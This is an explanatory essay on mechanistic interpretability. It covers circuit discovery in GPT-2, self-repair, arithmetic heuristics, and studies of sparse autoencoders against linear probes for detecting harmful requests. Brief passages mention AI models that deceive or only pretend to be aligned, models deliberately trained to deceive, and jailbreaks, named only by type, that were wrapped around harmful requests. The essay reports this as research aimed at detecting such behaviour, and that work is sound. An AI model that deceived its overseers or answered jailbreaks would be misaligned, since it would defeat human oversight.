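# How interpretability research changed course when complete circuits proved elusive

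## What a complete circuit was meant to be, and what researchers found instead

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. Its makers can therefore read every number in it without knowing why it gives a particular answer. Researchers work backwards from those numbers to a description a person can follow, much as an engineer might recover a program's logic from its compiled file. Many do this for AI safety, because if a model had learned to deceive its users, its internal computations might show it even if its outputs did not.

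The field took its present shape around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues, then studying image classifiers, proposed that networks consist of meaningful features joined by understandable algorithms, which they called circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how the programme then moved to language models. Researchers hoped to find the exact parts responsible for each behaviour, and perhaps one day to explain a whole network that way. The circuits they found had redundant parts, left some behaviour unexplained and came with long lists of special cases. Several leading groups have since changed their methods, and researchers disagree about whether those groups have given up the original aim or found a better way to pursue it.

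### The parts of a transformer, and how researchers test them

The usual object of study is the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more probable the model makes that token as the next one. Because layers only ever add to the stream, the final vector is, apart from some rescaling, a plain sum:

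final vector = starting vector + sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output)

So a researcher can take any one term of the sum and ask how far it pushed a particular logit up or down.

Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head might copy information about "Mary" forward to the position of the word "to". Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time, and each contains thousands of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its input, passes it through a function that suppresses negative values, and writes a fixed vector into the stream in proportion to the result. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input.

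Observing activations reveals only correlations, so researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activity. In ablation, they replace that activity with zero, an average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and see what changes. In activation patching, they choose a second prompt for the comparison. For example, they might run the model on "226 − 68 =" and on "21 + 17 =", copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer shifts. Path patching sends the copied value only to certain later components, which isolates a single connection.

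A circuit is a set of model components and connections claimed to carry out a given behaviour. To run a circuit on its own, a researcher ablates everything outside it and sees what it can still do.

### A circuit for one small task

The best-known attempt to find a complete circuit for a natural language behaviour was *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the non-profit lab Redwood Research. It studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. The team generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the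 difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues looked for this procedure by working backwards from the output. They patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names to find which attention heads directly affected the final logits, then which heads fed those heads, and so on towards the input. They identified 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

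| Class of head | Heads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detects at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detects the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steers the name mover heads away from the repeated name |
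| Name mover | 3 | Attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Pushes against the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Takes over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads, in the middle of this chain, carry two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where it first appeared. The team inverted or randomised each signal separately and found that the logit difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when inverted. So the heads mostly pass on a position in the sentence and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

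Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of how good such an account is. One is faithfulness: a circuit C is faithful to the whole model M if the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(M) is the model's average logit difference and F(C) is the average the circuit produces on its own. The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's performance.

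A high faithfulness score can be misleading. If a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which suffices for the task, a researcher who finds only one gets a perfect score but misses half the mechanism. Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to behave alike when the same set of components K is removed from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| must stay small for every choice of K. In this example, removing the sub-circuit the researcher found would break the circuit but leave the model working. Minimality requires the circuit to have no unnecessary components. For every component in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components whose removal leaves a circuit in which removing that component makes a real difference.

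All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some barely passed, with an effect of only 1 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit did less well on completeness. The number of subsets K grows exponentially, so the team tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for large gaps found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team learned little from them about what was missing. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well on faithfulness as the full one, which is a reason not to put much trust in a faithfulness score alone.

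Redwood also developed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which checks what the parts do as well as which parts matter. The researcher states which inputs should give interchangeable activations at each component, then swaps in activations from randomly chosen inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If a duplicate token head carries only the position of the first "John", its activation from any sentence with the repeated name in the same place should work equally well. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's performance holds up when all the swaps are made at once, and any drop in performance measures what the hypothesis got wrong.

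The largest omission was the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left them alone, so all the MLPs were still working as normal in every run of "the circuit". Ablating them one at a time did little harm except in the first layer. Ablating every MLP after the first took the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which means the wrong name scored higher than the right one. The circuit describes how attention heads move names around a sentence, but not what the MLPs contribute. That may be acceptable for a task that consists largely of moving a name from one place to another, but few tasks are like this, and MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters.

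The work did yield a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted, the model chose the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated John instead. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

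### Parts that stand in for missing parts

The team found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any ordinary ones. They ablated all three name mover heads at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over. The researchers suspected that the backups had formed because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages spare capacity.

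In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a model trained without dropout. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, read off from the sum in the residual stream. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts and everything downstream responds to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

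Two reactions in later layers caused this compensation. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution; in their leading example, removing layer 18 strengthened layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In addition, some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the favoured answer, and they lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. At the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the damage most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the damage accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream changes. Nearly all of the compensation at that layer came from the change in the MLPs.

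Self-repair can mislead a search for circuits. Suppose a layer contributes 2.0 to the correct logit. When a researcher ablates it, later layers make up 70 per cent of that contribution, so the measured loss is only 0.6. A second layer contributes 0.8 and nothing compensates for its removal, so its measured loss is 0.8. Ablation therefore ranks the second layer as more important than the first. Automated circuit searches rank components in much the same way. McGrath and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that the repair is usually partial, which means ablation still carries a signal. Their evidence covers whole layers, a single model and factual prompts, and they did not settle why training produces a safeguard against damage that never occurs in use. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed self-repair among the reasons why finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

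### Inside the MLPs

Arithmetic looks like a promising place to find an algorithm, because there are known algorithms for it. Researchers had already worked out the one that small networks learn when trained only on modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether general-purpose language models also learn an algorithm for arithmetic. They mainly studied Meta's Llama3-8B, with three other models as checks, and used two-operand arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" as prompts.

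Using patching, the researchers identified a handful of attention heads, which carry the operands and the operator to the last position, and most of the MLPs. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. That figure can't be compared with the 87 per cent for GPT-2 small, because the two teams scored performance differently and a circuit that keeps most of the MLPs whole owes part of its score to how much it keeps. The study is valuable because the researchers then looked inside the MLPs. From layer 16 on, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could read the answer at the last position, so they concentrated on the last 16 layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness on any one operation.

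Those neurons apply many separate rules rather than carrying out long subtraction. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another kind responds when the first operand is even. The prompt 226 − 68 triggers several such rules at once, and each adds a little to the logit of 158, which ends up the highest. Nikankin and colleagues called this a bag of heuristics. They used an automatic procedure to sort the top 3,200 neurons for each operation into types, matching a neuron to a type when the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the type should cover. The procedure found a type for 91 per cent of them.

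Ablation supported this account. Knocking out all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the prompts to which that rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and did less damage elsewhere. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because every sum draws on several rules. In saved checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics already accounted for most of the performance at the earliest stage when the model was decent at arithmetic, so they had not replaced a tidier mechanism during training.

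In one sense the method succeeded, since the researchers found the neurons, identified what most of them do and confirmed it by intervention. But the explanation is a catalogue with thousands of entries, and it does not reduce to a procedure that someone could check on paper. The types in the catalogue are also patterns that human observers happened to recognise, a limitation that Nikankin and colleagues acknowledged. The catalogue only weakly explains the model's mistakes. Sums that the model got wrong had, if anything, more applicable heuristic neurons than sums it got right, but together those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less.

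Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had fared worse a year earlier with factual recall. In December 2023 it reported on its attempt to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to the sport he plays. The team used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering 1,500 athletes and three sports. It first narrowed the problem to two early attention layers, which bring the parts of the name together on its last token, and five MLP layers, after which a linear probe could read off the sport. This reduced model still got the sport right for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes. The team had yet to explain how the five MLP layers, with some 10,000 neurons each, turn "Michael" plus "Jordan" into "basketball".

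The team could not fully explain how the model got from an athlete's name to a sport. One idea was that individual neurons recognise a full name in a single step, firing for Michael and Jordan together but for neither alone. But measurements showed that later neurons built on combinations that earlier ones had begun. Another idea was that the first few layers scramble each name into a unique code, as a hash function does, and the remaining layers look the code up. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance in the scrambling layers, but its accuracy rose steadily through them. The researchers stopped after six or seven months of full-time work, without claiming to have shown that the problem was insoluble.

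The team suggested that there may be nothing to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help a network work out that George Brett played baseball, so it has to store each fact separately, and training doesn't favour storing them in an orderly way. Toy networks trained to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers were no easier to read. The team recommended treating such layers as a lookup table whose inner workings can't be read, and studying its outputs and how later layers use them. It regarded the result as evidence against fully reverse-engineering a model, though not against interpretability as such. That seems about right for this case. How far it extends depends on how much of what matters in a model is memorised, which this test can't show because it used athletes and their sports, a subject chosen for having so little structure.

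### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The DeepMind team had chosen to study facts because it expected to find superposition there. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic", and a direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that superposition can occur. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but it kept all five when each was rare, representing them as five directions in the plane arranged like the points of a pentagon.

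Five features arranged as the points of a regular pentagon show why rarity matters. Neighbouring points lie 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while points further apart overlap by −0.81. If one feature is on at strength 1, its two neighbours appear to be on at 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are on, each cancels most of the other, and the same subtraction reduces both to zero. The feature between them, which is absent, receives 0.31 from each and comes out at 0.31. If features seldom occur together, the network seldom makes this error, and it can represent five features in two dimensions.

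If large models do the same, single neurons are the wrong thing to look at, because each would take part in many features and appear to respond to unrelated things. Many neurons do respond this way. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described one neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This suggests superposition but doesn't prove it, since neurons can become mixed in this way for other reasons. Barez and colleagues still classed superposition as a hypothesis in 2026, and the company Goodfire challenged it that year by going back to individual neurons.

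Elhage and colleagues saw two broad remedies, which could be combined. One could train models that have no superposition, or take an ordinary model and work out its feature directions afterwards. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried the first but gave it up at the time. Bricken and colleagues reported that, even when only one neuron could be active at once, a network trained to predict text could often do better by using a neuron to represent several features than by using it for one and ignoring the others. That left the second remedy, for which researchers used the sparse autoencoder, or SAE.

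An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x it gives

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Here b is a constant vector, or bias, each d is a dictionary direction of length one, and each f is a number, zero or greater, for how strongly that direction is present. The last term, e, is the error term: the part of the activation that the explanation fails to reconstruct. An entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers often read each latent as a single concept. The SAE computes the strengths in one step, by multiplying x (less a bias) by a learned matrix, adding another bias and setting negative results to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

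(squared length of e) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the f values in proportion to their total strength, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first part.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3.6, 4.3), with a bias of (0.5, 0.5) and three dictionary directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using only the third direction, at strength 5, gives (0.5, 0.5) + (3, 4) = (3.5, 4.5). The error is (0.1, −0.2), with squared length 0.05, so with λ = 1 the total loss is 5.05. The first two directions, at strengths 3.1 and 3.8, reproduce x exactly, but the loss is 6.9. Training therefore favours using one latent with a small error over using two with none. It would also lower the third direction's strength from 5 to 4.4, which makes the reconstruction worse but reduces the loss to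 4.69. This tendency to lower strengths is called shrinkage, and several later versions of the SAE were designed largely to remove it.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron matched it; the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second model, identical except for its random starting point, contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that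 of the first.

SAE latents were better units than neurons, and they revived the hope of complete circuits. But there were reasons for caution from the start. Bricken and colleagues had picked the Arabic latent and a few others partly because they were easy to check. They had also found no single measure of a dictionary's quality, since nobody knows the true features of a language model. An SAE also describes what is present at one place in a network but doesn't explain how the weights produced it. The DeepMind team therefore doubted that SAEs would have rescued its work on athletes, because a latent for "plays basketball" would confirm that the fact was present without explaining how it got there. Finally, the error term is as much a part of the model's computation as any latent, so any circuit built from latents inherits it. Anthropic's later attribution graphs, which map how latents influence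 one another, include it explicitly.

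## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It designed two new versions, the Gated SAE and the JumpReLU SAE, and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. In March 2025 the team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research. In the announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool, at recognising harmful requests.

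The team ran the comparison because nobody knew how well SAEs worked. Researchers had mostly judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few active latents, but better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better understanding of the model. By then Smith and colleagues also doubted that a single set of "true concepts" existed for an SAE to find. They thought an imperfect tool could still be useful, for example by exposing a model that was only pretending to be aligned. But they reasoned that a tool with that much potential should already be useful for something, so they picked a task that people outside interpretability cared about and compared SAEs with the best simple alternative.

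### How a probe works, and why latents might improve it

A linear probe has one weight for each number in an activation vector. To train one to detect harmful requests, a researcher collects requests labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), runs the model on each, and records the activation x at a chosen layer. The probe turns x into a probability that the request is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

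Here w·x means each weight times the matching activation, all added up (many versions also add a constant). Training adjusts the weights w to minimise the average, over all the examples, of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This loss is small when the probe gives harmful requests a high probability and harmless ones a low probability. Training the probe does not change the language model.

Suppose x = (2, 1) and the weights are currently (1, −1). Then w·x = 1 and p = 0.73. If the request is harmful, the loss is 0.31, and a training step moves the weights towards x in proportion to the gap between p and 1, which is 0.27. With a step size of 1, the weights become (1.54, −0.73) and p rises to 0.91. After many steps over thousands of examples, w is a direction in activation space that separates the two classes.

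In Gemma 2 9B, the model DeepMind used, x has 3,584 numbers. A probe that uses all of them is called dense, and it can use any pattern that happens to distinguish the two sets of examples. DeepMind's team found that its harmless requests included questions, while its harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting question marks, but it would then have failed on harmful questions. Statisticians call such a pattern a spurious correlation.

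Training probes on SAE latents was a possible remedy. To build a sparse probe, a researcher passes each activation through the SAE, ranks the latents by how much their average strength differs between harmful and harmless examples, and trains the same kind of classifier on only the top k. If latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, and harmful intent is a simple combination of a few of them, a sparse probe has little room to learn accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues therefore predicted that the dense probe would do better on data resembling its training data, but that the sparse probe would do better on unfamiliar data.

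### Recognising harmful requests

The team worked at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Its 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test set, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The researchers wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One told the model to play a role in a television show, and another added a string of characters found by an automated search. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking only how many words a dangerous-sounding passage contained. They labeled requests by the user's intent, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

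The 3,850 examples of unfamiliar data used requests from other datasets, including one of prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The two jailbreaks were absent from training, as were the harmless disguises, such as asking the model to repeat a passage in capitals.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on its training data, 1.0 on held-out data of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on similar data, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

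The SAEs' training data may explain part of their poor performance. The team had trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies, so these SAEs might have lacked latents for things that come up mainly in conversation. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on real chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

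The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. Some of the information a probe needs to recognise a new jailbreak was therefore in the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

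The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. The baseline also benefited from the SAE, because the team noticed the question marks while inspecting latents and then removed them from the data. But the team had decided beforehand that coming close to the baseline with a different method would count as encouraging, and the sparse probes mostly fell short of that too.

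Smith and colleagues could not tell why the prediction failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or it may be one, and the SAE learned those concepts badly or missed some of them, which a better SAE might fix. The SAE might also have represented the accidental patterns as neatly as the real ones, so that a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. The team said they were less sure than before that an ideal SAE should win this test.

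### Harder conditions and stronger baselines

A single task on which the baseline is nearly perfect can't show much about whether sparse autoencoders help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from whether a named athlete plays basketball to whether a headline ran on the front page. They looked for conditions in which an ordinary probe should struggle and starting from meaningful latents should help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, flipped up to half of the training labels at random, and, on eight tasks, tested the probes on altered text, such as prompts translated into another language.

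The researchers compared methods the way a practitioner would choose among them. The baselines were logistic regression (the linear probe described above, with a penalty on large weights), logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. This procedure guards against the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

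With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. Validation scores can't be trusted when training data are mislabelled or text is altered, so for those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it responded to the English words rather than their meaning.

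Several results looked good for SAEs until Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when the probe took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, instead of reading only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. The researchers then built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, with one learned vector to weight each token and another to score it. The SAE win rate dropped to 8.7 per cent.

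The results were similar when the researchers used SAEs to find faults in datasets. In a set of human and AI-written texts, a latent that separated the two fairly well responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended with one, while the human texts often ended with a space. The researchers found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. In a set of sentences labelled for grammar, both methods helped them find ungrammatical sentences that the dataset marked as correct. SAEs kept some advantage there, because a single latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. SAEs were also convenient, since descriptions of many latents were already online.

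Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the older designs to the newer ones. This result bears directly on the kind of research that DeepMind gave up. The two projects were not independent, however, because Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was the study's senior author, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

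### Steering, and the trouble with labels

Researchers had hoped to use latents for steering as well as detection. In steering, they add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built largely at Stanford, tested both uses on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote example texts with and without each concept, and the team used these texts to train the rival methods.

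In the steering tests, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to insert a concept into the reply. Another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method gets no credit for inserting a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into a reply that no longer makes sense.

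| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activations on texts without a concept from the average activations on texts with it. It beat SAEs on both tests. In steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked better than every other method.

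The two SAE rows suggest that much of the trouble in detection came from the latents' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Evidently, many dictionaries contained a usable latent with the wrong description. Language models write these descriptions automatically, and Wu and colleagues noted that the descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss broader ideas. Choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering, however.

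Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) addressed the problem of labels in *Steering LLMs?* and offered a partial rebuttal. They matched latents to the tags that users put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the latents that best tracked a tag and also seemed able to affect the model's output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. SAEs then came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, though still behind prompting. But the procedure keeps only the best 50 or so matches from each site. The result shows that a well-chosen latent can steer well, but someone with a particular concept in mind still has to hope that the dictionary contains it.

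Being easy to interpret doesn't make a latent much more useful for steering either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and ranked them both by how well a language model could describe their latents and by how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in roughly 65 per cent of pairs. Among the latents that steered best, the relationship disappeared.

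### Checking SAEs against known features and random ones

These tests all measure whether SAEs are useful, not whether they find the features they are meant to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the latter directly by creating the features themselves. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activations by adding together about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. These conditions are very favourable, since nobody knows either number for a real model.

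When some features were common and others very rare, as seems to be the case in language models, the SAEs captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four kinds recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which allows exactly a fixed number of latents to be active on each input, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. So the failure doesn't apply to every SAE, but a good reconstruction is clearly weak evidence that the latents are right. When frequencies were uneven, the features that SAEs recovered were almost all frequent ones, which is a worry for safety work because the feature that matters may seldom be active.

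Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal SAEs on real models with deliberately handicapped versions. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The result is less damning than it sounds, because the constraint still allowed up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length to come from training. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6 and reconstruction became much worse, although sparse probing hardly suffered. Korznikov and colleagues presented the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. It does weaken the older evidence in their favour, because a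 high interpretability score is fairly easy to get.

### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Position* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) that in each of the negative results, the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect, promote or remove it. Many other methods do this well, and an SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction loses information. The successes come from tasks where the goal is to discover the concept. For example, one project used SAEs to find out which themes in a headline predict clicks. Researchers can't train a linear probe for that task, because they can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of yet.

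This accounts for the pattern well, including DeepMind's own results, in which the SAE did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent but found the question marks. It doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues had found dataset flaws with an ordinary probe, once they thought to look at what it responded to. If SAEs mostly recover common features, as in the synthetic test, they may also miss the rare ones that someone auditing a model for hidden problems would most want to find.

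Researchers discussing DeepMind's post disagreed about how much its negative results counted against SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the harmful-intent experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. He saw no strong reason to expect that they would. Even an SAE that broke activations into perfectly clear concepts, with nothing missing, might not yield sparse probes that generalise better, he argued. Nanda replied that this experiment was only part of why he had changed his mind. Attempts at several tasks had failed, researchers kept finding defects in SAEs, and the few successes were either contrived or a matter of discovery. He wrote that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

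Marks also argued that if a simple method does as well as an SAE, the SAE's success is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seemed, and fewer tasks may need interpretability at all. He counted a linear probe as an ordinary machine-learning baseline when a researcher uses it only to classify, without examining its direction. On that view, DeepMind's result should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, not just in SAEs. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability generally.

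Marks had in mind a different use for sparse autoencoders, in which a researcher knows what to look for but can't collect examples that isolate it. Neither probes nor Peng and colleagues' argument quite fits this case. For instance, it may be hard to gather data that separates a model reporting what it believes from a model reporting what its human judge believes, because the two usually agree. In earlier work, Marks and others had taken a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender, and removed the latents that looked gender-related without using any gender labels. A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later did well here too. Marks took that to mean the example had been too easy, and still thought few other methods could address the underlying problem. Another participant in the discussion didn't expect the problem to arise in practice if researchers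 put significant effort into creating the data.

### What DeepMind stopped, and why

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least for the short term. They kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring odd behaviour, and said they might resume the research if someone made progress on the main defects. They thought the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs, and that those who carried on should study why SAEs fail instead of pursuing small improvements in reconstruction. The team planned to move to comparing related models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

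Google DeepMind also kept producing SAEs. On 19 December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). The release also includes transcoders, related tools that predict a component's output from its input. The team said the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, in a statement quoted by Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, attributed the release to a surge of work by others who were using SAEs to trace how models carry out multi-step tasks. The new SAEs use Matryoshka training, a change to the training objective that the March post had called promising. Even so, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirmed that fundamental research on SAEs was still not a priority.

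The team had two reasons for the decision. One was that SAEs give a messy picture. Weakly active latents often have no clear meaning, and neither do many of the latents that activate on more than about a tenth of all tokens. A latent for a general concept may also fail to activate where a more specific one is active, a defect known as absorption. The other reason was that simpler tools, the probes, worked well enough. This second reason seems to have mattered more, because the team had said at the outset that a rough approximation would do if it was useful, so a messy SAE that beat the probes would have been acceptable. The messiness mattered mainly because it made the team doubt that a little more work would reverse the result.

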